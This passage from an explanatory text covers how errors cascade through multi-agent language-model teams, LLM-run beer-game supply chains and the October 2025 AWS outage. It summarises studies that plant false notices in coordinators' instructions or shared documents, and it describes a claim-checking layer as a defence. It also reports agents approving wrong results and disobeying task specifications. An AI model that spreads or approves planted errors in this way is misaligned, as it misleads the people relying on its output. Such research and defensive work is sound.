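Whether the claim spreads or dies out depends on the spectral radius of the connections, ρ(A). If every agent repeats everything it reads to all its readers, the spectral radius is the factor by which the number of copies of a message grows per round in the long run. If five agents all read one another, each copy produces four more, so the radius is 4. If four workers communicate only through a hub, one message from the hub becomes four, but each worker's reply reaches only the hub. The number of copies therefore quadruples every two rounds, and the radius is 2.

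The early growth factor per round is 1 − δ + βρ(A). It exceeds 1, and the claim spreads, when

βρ(A) > δ

This is the condition for a loop gain above 1, which the two booksellers met with a single loop, extended to a whole network.

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from experiments with five agents. When all five could read one another, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. This makes βρ(A) 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, about 59 times δ, and the early growth factor about 2.46. With only five agents, the claim soon runs out of new agents to reach, so we need the full rule to calculate later rounds. If one agent starts with the claim, expected adoption rises from 20 per cent to 49, 78, 92 and 96 per cent over four rounds and levels off at about 97. Even if every agent dropped the claim after each round (δ = 1), it would still spread at first, with a growth factor of 1.48, because each copy would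 already have produced more than one new copy on average.

Xie and colleagues based these two estimates on which agents repeated a random, meaningless codeword, not on how false statements spread. Agents had no reason to reject the codeword, so a correction rate near zero is unsurprising. The researchers also fitted the rule to runs in which agents received false instructions. The correction rates were again 0.02 or less, but the fit was much looser, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

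### Why one-way chains are different

In a one-way chain, a message moves one place along each round and never returns. The spectral radius ρ(A) is therefore 0, so βρ(A) cannot exceed δ however readily the agents copy each other. Xie and colleagues used such a chain in their calibration, with each agent feeding only the next, yet the codeword had reached 92 per cent of the agents by the fifth round.

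The condition concerns whether a claim can keep multiplying, whereas a chain only passes it downstream. An error can therefore affect only the agents that come after it, but those may be nearly all the agents in the pipeline, including the one that delivers the result.

How far an error spreads down a chain depends on β, the probability that an agent adopts a false claim each time it reads it, and on how much each agent reads. Suppose β is 0.6 and the first of four agents makes a false claim. If each agent reads only the previous message, the fourth agent adopts the claim with probability 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. If each agent reads everything written so far, as in the LangChain pipeline that Xie and colleagues tested, the probability rises to about 85 per cent, because the fourth agent can read the claim up to three times. This assumes that each reading is an independent chance to adopt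 the claim. Passing along the full history preserves useful detail, but it also makes a repeated error look better supported.

If even one agent can send work back to the agent before it, the two form a loop, the radius rises to at least 1, and a claim can circulate whenever β is greater than δ. Many pipelines allow this, for example so that a tester can return faulty code to a programmer. The programmer can then fix mistakes, but a mistake by the tester can also get into the code.

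### One outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then tested six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. Each team had three or four agents. The researchers placed the false claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the standing instructions of the coordinator, or of the first agent if the team had no coordinator.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2 per cent did. The error moved step by step along the chains. In teams with a hub, it spread to all the workers once the hub had adopted it, and where all the agents could read one another, the spread took no more than three messages. Some teams had a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but this didn't stop the spread, perhaps because a reviewer with no outside information has nothing to compare the notice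 with.

The notice spread much further from a hub than from a worker. In both frameworks with a hub, it reached 100 per cent when planted at the hub, but only 15.9 per cent in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph when planted at a worker. If these are shares of agents, even the worker that received the notice often failed to act on it, since one agent in a team of four is 25 per cent.

Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to the hub's position in the network. But in their model, with one hub and three workers, an error at the hub should initially have only about 1.7 times the effect of an error at a worker, and the observed ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. The agents' roles probably explain much of the rest, since workers are set up to carry out a manager's instructions, while a manager compares and filters what the workers report. The model can't represent this difference because it has only one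 β.

Correcting the error later also meant undoing more work. When the researchers stepped in at the second step, about one round of work contained the error, compared with 2.9 rounds at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth. These figures measure how much work would need repair, but not whether the repair becomes less likely to succeed.

Xie and colleagues also put false claims into ordinary messages instead of an agent's own instructions. Bare claims rarely reached the final product. The main exception was MetaGPT on a set of mathematics problems, where they did so in 46.7 per cent of runs. Claims made to look credible got through far more often. The 100 per cent figure therefore applies to an error from a source that the agents had little reason to question. This is realistic, for instance when someone forgets to update a configuration file, but it isn't the typical case.

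### Tracking claims between agents

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues built a software layer that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. If the layer can neither confirm nor refute a claim, it either passes the claim on with a warning label or checks it more fully against outside evidence, depending on how strict the setting is.

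The layer kept the planted claim out of the final product in 89 per cent of runs at its fastest setting and 94 per cent at its strictest. Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it kept the claim out in only 32 per cent. Two existing guards kept it out in more than three quarters of runs, but mostly by stopping the work. At most 16 per cent of their runs gave a usable and clean result, compared with at least 88 per cent for the new layer.

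This protection used more tokens (the pieces of text developers pay for when they use a model) and took longer than self-review. The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens per clean result, compared with 12,700 for self-review, and took 218 seconds instead of 92. The fastest setting used 21,200 tokens and took 150 seconds. Protection was also weaker than average in some cases. In LangGraph, the fastest setting kept out one type of disguised claim only 58 per cent of the time.

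When the researchers left the checks running but removed the layer's power to block or return a message, the layer kept the claim out in only 3.1 per cent of runs, barely better than the 2.2 per cent with no protection. It still used almost 35,000 tokens. Detecting an error is of little use if the next agent receives it anyway. The same problem affects any monitoring system that sends alerts nobody has time to act on.

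In the model, the layer reduces β. For LangGraph, its estimated value fell from 0.42 to 0.07 at the fastest setting. That was still too high to meet the model's condition for the claim to die out, but the growth factor was only about 1.12, and 18 per cent of the agents had adopted the claim by the end, instead of 80 per cent. A growth factor slightly above 1 does limited harm if the job finishes after a few rounds. Xie and colleagues describe their threshold as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

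The layer may not work as well elsewhere, because it checked uncertain claims against a collection of facts that the researchers had built themselves. A company could build a similar collection for its product codes or database addresses, but that would be much harder for a pipeline that investigates something nobody knows yet.

### One misinformed agent, or a whole team

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared an error that reaches one agent with the same error in material the whole team reads. They used questions that can be answered only by combining facts from several documents, and ran each one with and without the error. They tested six types of team, including a simple sequence, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy.

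Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared material, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. Agents can often correct, outvote or ignore a teammate's mistake because they have better information, but they can't easily do this if all of them have read the same false document.

This result helps explain why the other experiments seem to conflict. A false instruction to a hub spreads much like an error in shared material, because the hub passes it to all the other agents, whereas an error by one worker usually stays small. If a company has limited time for checking, the original brief and the shared files deserve more attention than any single agent's output.

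More capable models didn't solve the problem. The largest of the three, with 122 billion parameters, was the most accurate in every arrangement when there was no planted error, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared material. The size of the loss also depended on the type of team. With the smaller Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent when every agent could read every other agent's output, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in a team that revised its work through feedback.

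Yu and colleagues also built a model of error spread, called REPA, which drops the assumption that all agents respond in the same way. They compare the clean and faulty runs to measure how much changes in earlier messages alter what each agent reads, and how much changes in what it reads alter what it writes. They then multiply these effects along each route from the source of the error to the final answer and add up the results.

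Suppose one agent sends its work to two others, which both report to a fourth. If each agent passes on half of any error it receives, each route carries 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the original error, and the two together carry 0.5. If one of the middle agents checks more carefully and passes on only a tenth, the total falls to 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3. Improving that agent further could remove at most another 0.05, because the rest of the error arrives by the other route.

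REPA treats each pass round a loop as a separate step, so the sum always ends and no threshold is needed. This makes it better suited to one-way chains and short jobs, where the spectral radius is of little use. Its ranking of conditions by predicted vulnerability had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for a method that related the planted error directly to the final answer. REPA was only slightly better than that method at predicting the size of the effect.

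The model was useful for choosing where to intervene. Giving retrieved documents to a single agent that REPA had selected raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and used 16 per cent more tokens. These results call for caution because all three models came from the same Qwen family and a language model did the scoring. In the prediction tests, the scorer also received a note about the planted error, with an instruction to ignore it, which may have made the predictions look better than they were.

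### When a team does better than one agent

Someone deciding whether to build a pipeline needs to know not only how a planted error affects a team, but also whether a single agent would do the job better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving both the same tools and similar computing budgets.

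Whether a team did better than a single agent depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63 per cent of the time and a single agent 35 per cent, because the agents could research different sources in parallel and the coordinator could combine what they found. In Minecraft planning tasks, every type of team did worse than a single agent, which succeeded 57 per cent of the time. A team whose members worked separately succeeded 17 per cent of the time. To craft one type of wall, for instance, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed a separate agent, and used much of its budget on messages.

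Kim and colleagues also report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in teams of independent agents and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produce, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how many more tasks fail. The independent agents never exchanged messages, so an error couldn't pass from one to another. Overall, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, but the financial team with a coordinator cut failures from 65 to 37 per cent.

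The lower figure for teams with a coordinator fits the results for hubs. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the coordinator usually caught a worker's error before it reached the final answer. The team is still exposed to the coordinator's own errors, because no other agent is in a position to catch them.

### Failures that don't begin with a false claim

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures that arose on their own. They collected 1,642 records from seven frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Their classification, MAST, puts these types into three groups. Some failures come from the system's design, such as an agent disobeying its task specification. Others arise between agents, as when one ignores another's input or guesses instead of asking for clarification. The rest concern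 verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

Many of these failures involve no false claim. If an agent withholds a fact or stops before the job is finished, the result can be wrong even though every message was true. A layer that checks claims would let all those messages through. Cemri and colleagues found that one change to a workflow raised success by 9.4 per cent. They also argued, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better models alone won't remove all the failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly structured organisation.

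*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of failure in a forecasting pipeline with no planted error. The early stages supplied only thin evidence, the later stages never checked whether it was substantial, and the pipeline ended with a confident probability. No agent needed to state anything false, because each stage treated the previous one's work as more reliable than it was. In another run, agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared.

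Newer models still often miss errors when checking results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and found that approving a wrong result was the failure that best separated unsuccessful runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66 per cent of the unsuccessful runs and 14 per cent of the successful ones. Two other models had higher rates in both groups, and the gap was also wide.

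MAST may not cover the systems that companies are starting to build, because it came from teams of agents that shared a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) considers agents that each keep private information, and adds failures that a shared workspace would prevent. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs. Some of MAST's failure types, such as losing the shared conversation history, no longer apply.

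It is uncertain how much we can learn about such systems from the planted-error experiments. Planting an error shows how far it spreads, but not how often agents make such errors. Suppose an error in the coordinator's instructions ruins every job it touches. If that happens in one job in a thousand, the pipeline may still be worth running, but at one in ten it probably isn't. Xie and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish between these cases. The planted notice was also chosen to be plausible, and the other agents may have had no way to check it. Real errors are often easier to spot, though they are harder to spot in a monoculture.

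The models used are another limitation. Xie and colleagues don't say which model ran their agents, Yu and colleagues used fairly small open models, and the strongest models Kim and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best available. Stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes and catch more of them. They may also follow a coordinator's instructions more reliably, which helps only when the instructions are right.

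## A supply chain that meets one change in demand

A supplier who receives an order for twelve cases of beer will treat it as evidence of what customers want, even though it is only a request. If the order is larger than real demand, the supplier will order too much, and so will the supplier's supplier. This can happen even if everyone is trying to keep costs down.

As a result, orders vary more at each step away from the customer, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term when they noticed that parents bought Pampers at a fairly constant rate, while orders from shops fluctuated and orders from wholesalers fluctuated even more. Researchers have since studied the effect in people, in simple ordering formulas and in language models, so we can compare all three on similar tasks.

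### The beer game

The beer game is a classroom exercise that dates from the 1960s. Four players each run one business in a supply chain. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Every week, each player receives a delivery, ships what their customer has ordered and decides how much to order. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes but can't yet ship costs $1. The team tries to minimise its total cost.

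Beer arrives at least four weeks after a player orders it, or three weeks after the factory starts brewing. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the rules forbid the players to discuss their plans.

The chain starts in a steady state, with customers buying four cases a week, every player ordering four, and every stage holding 12 cases in stock. The only change comes in week 5, when customers start buying eight cases a week, and they continue to do so until the end of the game.

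*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; published in *Management Science* in 1989) analysed 11 games with reliable records. The 44 players included students and senior executives.

| | Highest weekly order (cases) | Week of highest order | Variance of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Retailer | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 16 | 23 |
| Distributor | 27 | 21 | 45 |
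| Factory | 32 | 20 | 72 |

An increase of four cases a week at the shop had become an increase of 28 at the factory. Shortages then turned into gluts as the extra beer arrived, and orders collapsed. The average team spent $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, using only the information the players had, would have spent $204. The best possible play might have cost even less. The true gap between the teams and the rule was probably a little wider, because Sterman discarded some games for bookkeeping errors, which the teams with the highest costs were slightly more likely to make.

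### Forgetting what is already on its way

Some extra ordering is reasonable. Players seem to have aimed to keep roughly the 12 cases of stock they started with. With a four-week delay, a stage that sells eight cases a week instead of four needs 32 cases on order, up from 16, to keep its stock steady. It therefore has to order 16 cases more than it sells, but only once. The next stage up can't tell this adjustment from a lasting rise in demand.

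The players made this much worse by ignoring orders they had already placed. Suppose a player is 12 cases short and orders 12 extra. The shelves are no fuller the next week, so the player orders another 12. By the time the first delivery arrives, the player has ordered 48 extra cases to fill a gap of 12. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

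Sterman fitted a decision rule to each player's orders and estimated that players took account of only 34 per cent, on average, of the beer on its way to them. Only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds. The factory player for a team called Grizzly counted none of it, and raised orders from 4 cases to 50 when the distributor's rose from 4 to 20. But one careful player can dampen a swing that others have created. The factory player for another team, Suds, counted all the beer on its way and corrected about a third of any shortage each week. The Suds distributor's orders swung more widely than those of Grizzly's distributor, reaching 50 cases, but the Suds factory's orders swung about 15 per cent less than its distributor's.

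Few players realised that customer demand had risen once and stayed at eight cases. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch it, most drew a wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases and then fell. Some refused to believe the true pattern.

### Swings without mistakes

A machine that kept track of every order would not solve the problem. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) shows that a retailer can count every case on order and still make demand look more variable than it is.

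The retailer expects future weekly demand to equal the average of the last p weeks. It tries to have L weeks' worth of that demand in stock or on order, where L is the lead time (an order placed at the end of week 1 arrives at the start of week 1 + L). Each week, it replaces what it has just sold and adds any change in its target. When a new week enters the average, the oldest one drops out, so the average changes by the difference between them divided by p. The target changes by L times that amount:

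order = D_new + (L/p)(D_new − D_old) = (1 + L/p) D_new − (L/p) D_old

Here D_new is the latest week's demand and D_old is the demand p weeks earlier. If demand is independent from week to week, we get the variance of the orders by squaring the two multipliers and adding them. Compared with the variance of demand, it is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

This is a minimum, because a retailer that also adjusts its safety stock to recent variability will order even more erratically. The result assumes that demand varies randomly around a stable average and that the retailer can return surplus beer for free. The second assumption is unrealistic, but simulations suggest it makes little difference.

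With L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. If each of four stages forecasts from the orders it receives, the ratios multiply, and the variance at the factory is at least 2.12⁴, or about 20 times that of customer demand. If all four stages see what customers buy and use the same forecast, their lead times add up to 8, and the ratio is 1 + 16/5 + 128/25, or about 9.3. Sharing the information removes more than half of the variance, but much of it remains.

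The same rule also makes orders swing after a single change in demand. If customer demand rises from four cases a week to eight and stays there, the retailer orders 9.6 cases a week for five weeks and then eight. The factory's orders rise to about 19, fall below 2 five weeks later, and then settle near eight. These figures aren't comparable with the human ones because the delays here are shorter than in the beer game. The increase is multiplied once per stage and stops at the factory, whereas the booksellers' loop gain multiplied the price again every day.

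*The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by the same four researchers, points out that the effect would vanish if no stage updated its target, since each would pass on the order it received. But stock would then stay too low after a lasting rise in demand. A longer average is a compromise. With p = 20, the variance only about doubles over four stages, but the chain takes much longer to adjust to a real change.

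The bullwhip effect therefore has at least two causes, and it can persist when one is removed. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that it still occurred in a version of the game where all players knew how likely each level of demand was and so had no need to forecast from recent orders.

The effect is usually smaller in real companies. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, a study of 4,689 public American companies between 1974 and 2008, found that about two thirds bought more erratically than they sold. On average, purchases varied about 16 per cent more than demand.

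### Language models against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four roles and compared the models' results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. They had first described some of the models' results in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. David Simchi-Levi was also one of the four researchers behind the formula.

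In a 20-week game, the student teams spent $3,207 on average. Without any help, GPT-5 mini spent $2,142, Llama 4 Maverick $2,080 and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, only $728. (The paper's list of costs labels the Qwen model Qwen2.5 3B.) Older models did much worse than the students. GPT-4o mini spent $7,093 and Llama 3.3 70B spent $11,743.

However, seven of the 11 student teams spent less than GPT-5 mini's average. Four teams that spent between $4,700 and $8,800 raised the human average, and the researchers had already excluded a twelfth team as an anomaly because it spent $208,920. Qwen's lead is more convincing, since only one student team spent less.

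Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found a similar pattern with DeepSeek and GPT models. The agents knew that customer demand varied randomly between zero and eight, but the bullwhip effect still appeared. Like people, they gave too little weight to orders already on their way. The average variance of their orders was between 29 and 58, depending on the model, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 for people at two American universities. The medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the people, so the agents' main advantage was that their orders rarely swung to extremes.

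### The same game, thirty times

A company that lets agents place its orders needs to know how badly a run can go. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week version 30 times with each model, keeping customer demand and the instructions the same.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
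| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Spending varied even more among the student teams. In this version, the six teams that Long and colleagues counted spent between $1,583 and $14,755, and a seventh, which they excluded, spent $79,879. But each team had different people and played only once, whereas the agents' results varied even though the same model received the same instructions and faced the same customers.

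Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Each week, the retailer's orders were similar across runs, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely, and these differences grew over time. The effect remained even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. With demand that steady, the forecasting rule of Chen and colleagues would have kept orders constant, but the agents varied theirs. A slightly odd order changed the stock levels that later decisions depended on, and the delays allowed the differences to build up.

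Long and colleagues asked the model for each order 10 or even 100 times and used the most common answer, which should have helped if the problem were only random noise in its answers. But the runs still varied widely. The researchers concluded that the model had no stable ordering policy, so more samples tended to repeat the same poor reasoning.

Two other remedies worked better. One was the spending limit, a simple circuit breaker that stopped agents from placing enormous orders after running out of stock. It was set at twice total customer demand, which no real company knows in advance. A limit set too low would also block a sensible response to a real surge in demand.

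The other remedy was to train the model on simulated games, rewarding orders that led to lower costs. One shared model learned from all four positions, and copies of it then ran the stages without communicating. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Rewards for the shared model also depended on each stage's own later costs, so the benefit seems to have come from pooling experience. A monoculture was an advantage in this case, but the result may be difficult to reproduce in practice because the stages of a real supply chain often belong to companies that don't share their data.

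### More information and better agents don't always help

Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7 to 38 per cent for all four models that Long and colleagues tested. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the newer models did worse with these additions than with the current week's figure alone. Data on stock and on beer in transit helped little and often made the swings worse.

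Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that sharing stock and backlog figures made orders steadier for every model they tested. The two groups used different models and patterns of demand, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. A company would have to test each kind of information with its own agents.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced one agent in a chain of weaker models with a stronger one. This helped somewhat when the stronger agent was the retailer. At any of the three stages further up, the stronger agent lowered its own costs but made the whole chain's costs higher than with weaker models alone. It was reasoning more carefully about orders that were already distorted, and it had been told to minimise its own costs. Total costs were lowest when all four agents were strong and shared information.

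### When removing people steadied the chain

People caused most of the swings in the original beer game, so removing them can make the system more stable here. Replacing all four players with a capable model did so when demand followed the standard pattern, and did so more reliably with a spending limit or joint training. Older models didn't make the system more stable. The game is a famous exercise with a known solution, which may have been in the models' training data.

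A less familiar disturbance gave worse results. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) placed a port between the factory and an importer. On day 11, all the agents learned that a typhoon had a 50 per cent chance of closing the port. On day 15, a second forecast raised the chance to 70 per cent or lowered it to 30. A closure would last three days and hold up about 12 units, so a sensible importer would respond to the first warning by adding about 6 units (0.5 × 12) to its target stock.

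The warning that the port might close lowered the average cost of a chain that followed the best simple ordering rule. It raised the average cost of the chains run by each of the four language models, although the increase was statistically significant for only two. Even when the port did close, the warning didn't measurably reduce the agents' costs. The language models ordered up to about four times as many extra units as the chain that followed the rule, and most of them also stocked up at the retailer and wholesaler, which the port doesn't supply directly.

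Nobody has yet shown that people would have handled the typhoon better. *MANGO Arena* (2026), another test of agents in a disrupted supply chain, includes a plan for student teams to face the same disruptions as the models.

These experiments also replaced people who placed orders, not people who checked them. In Sterman's game, nobody could check the orders, because no player could see both the customers' demand of eight cases a week and the factory's order of 32. Anyone who saw both figures would have had good reason to question the factory's order, whether a person or a language model had placed it.

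## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

In October 2025, a fault in the automation behind one Amazon database service spread through much of the company's cloud and disrupted thousands of websites and apps. The programs at fault followed fixed rules, and no language model was involved. The case is useful here because Amazon published the full sequence of events within days, so we can follow a real cascade step by step.

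Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents computing power and storage to other organisations. The outage in its northern Virginia region lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 PM the next day. The outage-tracking service Downdetector received more than 17 million reports of problems at 3,500 organisations, including Snapchat and Roblox (Goodin, 2025, *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*).

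### How an address disappeared

Many apps, and many of AWS's own services, keep their data in a database service called DynamoDB. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. DNS returns a list of addresses for load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. Load balancers fail and new ones join all the time, so AWS uses automation to keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date.

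AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which to use and how much traffic to send to each. Three Enactors apply the plans, running independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the addresses one at a time, and if another Enactor is updating the same address, it retries until it succeeds.

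On 19 October, two of the Enactors (call them A and B) interacted as follows:

1. A checked that its plan was new and started work, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on writing newer plans. B took one of the newest and quickly applied it to every address.
3. A, still working through its old plan, reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote B's newer version. A's check was by now out of date.
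4. B ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted A's plan, which was now in use, and the main address lost all its entries.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. It happened even though every step followed its rule. Without the clean-up, DynamoDB would have had an outdated list of load balancers, many of which probably still worked, until the next plan replaced it. A second check at the moment of writing would have stopped A, and a rule against deleting the plan in use would have stopped B. The third and fourth steps could happen only because AWS ran several Enactors for safety, which fits Perrow's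 warning that backups can create new kinds of accident.

Language-model agents can make the same mistake when they share files. An agent that opens a document, works on it for twenty minutes and saves its version can erase a colleague's newer edits, even if the document was current when the agent opened it.

Gergely's analysis for software engineers, *What caused the large AWS outage?*, points out that Amazon's account doesn't explain why Enactor A was so slow, or whether an Enactor had ever fallen so far behind before.

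### How the failure spread

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the outage continued for almost twelve more.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's main address becomes empty and new connections fail |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers identify the address record as the source |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key internal tools |
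| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the addresses; the server manager starts to recover, then collapses |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the server manager |
| 5:28 AM | The server manager has recovered; delayed network updates start to go out |
| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects the load balancers' failing health checks |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover |
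| 10:36 AM | Network updates are back to normal speed |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic failover on again |

The server manager looks after the physical machines that host AWS customers' virtual servers. It holds a lease on each machine, a temporary record that it must renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the first failure, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but a machine without a lease could not start new ones.

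When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the manager tried to renew the leases across the whole region, but there were so many that the attempts timed out. It queued further attempts, which added to its backlog. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The original fault was gone, but the manager made no progress until engineers reduced its work and restarted parts of it, which cleared the queues.

When it recovered, hours of delayed network configurations went out at once, and the system that distributes them fell behind. Each new virtual server needs a configuration before it can communicate, so new servers started but were not yet connected.

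A separate system checks the health of the load balancers and the servers behind them, and withdraws any that fail. It began using new servers before their network configuration had arrived, so some working machines failed their checks. They often passed the next check, and the system put them back. This switching, called flapping, overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, a safeguard that moves traffic away from a group of data centres that seems to have failed. The failover withdrew healthy capacity and left some applications without enough to handle their traffic.

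Redshift, a data analysis service, automatically tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but the replacements couldn't start, so some customers' databases were stuck halfway through the change. Engineers restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than a day after the outage began. The website where customers ask AWS for help moved to another region as planned, but an account system then sent it invalid answers, which made the site lock out legitimate users. The site's designers had prepared for the account system to fail but not for it to send invalid answers.

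### A bad state that outlasts its cause

The server manager's collapse is a good example of a metastable failure, a bad state that persists after its trigger has gone. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) apply the term to systems whose operators don't control how much work arrives. They regard the feedback loop that sustains the bad state as the root cause, since many different triggers can start the loop.

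Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, writes in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* that a system in this state can keep completing requests, but too late to be useful because the clients have stopped waiting. Brooker also thinks the paper overstates its novelty, because specialists in control systems and other fields already knew of such behaviour.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how retries can have this effect. The simulated server can handle 35 requests per time step, and clients send 30. Clients resend each unanswered request every four steps.

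Suppose a server can handle 35 requests per step and clients send 30. If a brief surge leaves 60 requests waiting, the server clears the backlog in 12 steps. If the surge leaves 180, a new request waits about five steps. That is longer than the clients' four-step limit, so they send every request at least twice. The server then receives at least 60 requests per step, and the growing queue causes still more retries. The system won't recover by itself, even if the surge is over and clients have no more real work than before. This happens once the backlog passes roughly 140 requests, the number the server can handle in four steps.

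A retry rule that is harmless below the boundary therefore does severe damage above it. Brooker points out that this makes retries look better than they are. They lower the error rate on an ordinary day, so engineers who review that rate every week may add more retries, which makes a small outage more likely to become a long one.

Some retry overloads end without help. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes a test in which Lambda, an AWS service that runs code on demand, sent a growing load to DynamoDB. Lambda expanded almost immediately, but DynamoDB took longer to add capacity and rejected some requests, which Lambda then retried. DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise. It also added more capacity than it needed, much as players of the beer game over-ordered, and its costs rose by about 20 per cent.

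The server manager's failure fits the definition best of those in October. It was still stuck nearly two hours after its trigger ended at 2:25 AM. The empty address record also outlasted the delay that caused it and remained until someone repaired it, but no feedback loop sustained it.

The flapping health checks are harder to classify. They formed a loop, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that metastable failures can appear as oscillation as well as overload. The researchers studied one such oscillation at a gaming platform, where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. But AWS engineers switched off failover an hour before network updates returned to normal, so we can't tell whether the flapping would have continued without its cause. AWS didn't use the word "metastable" to describe any of these failures. Aleksey Charapko, one of Bronson's co-authors, told Payette (2025),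 in *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*, that it would be no surprise if metastable failure was at least part of the cause.

If the October 2025 outage was metastable, it would not have been AWS's first. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and judged that at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Across all the companies they studied, retries sustained more than half of the metastable failures, and engineers directly reduced the load in more than 55 per cent. These figures are approximate because companies mainly publish their severe incidents and often leave out the details needed to identify the feedback loop that sustains a metastable failure.

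Huang and colleagues also explain that companies run systems so close to the boundary because it saves a lot of money. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests per second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90 per cent of requests, the service can accept 3,000 per second and send only 300 to the database. But if the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. As with the bookseller whose price stayed at $137, people can learn little from a long record of normal operation about how close the system is to trouble.

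### What the engineers did and what Amazon changed

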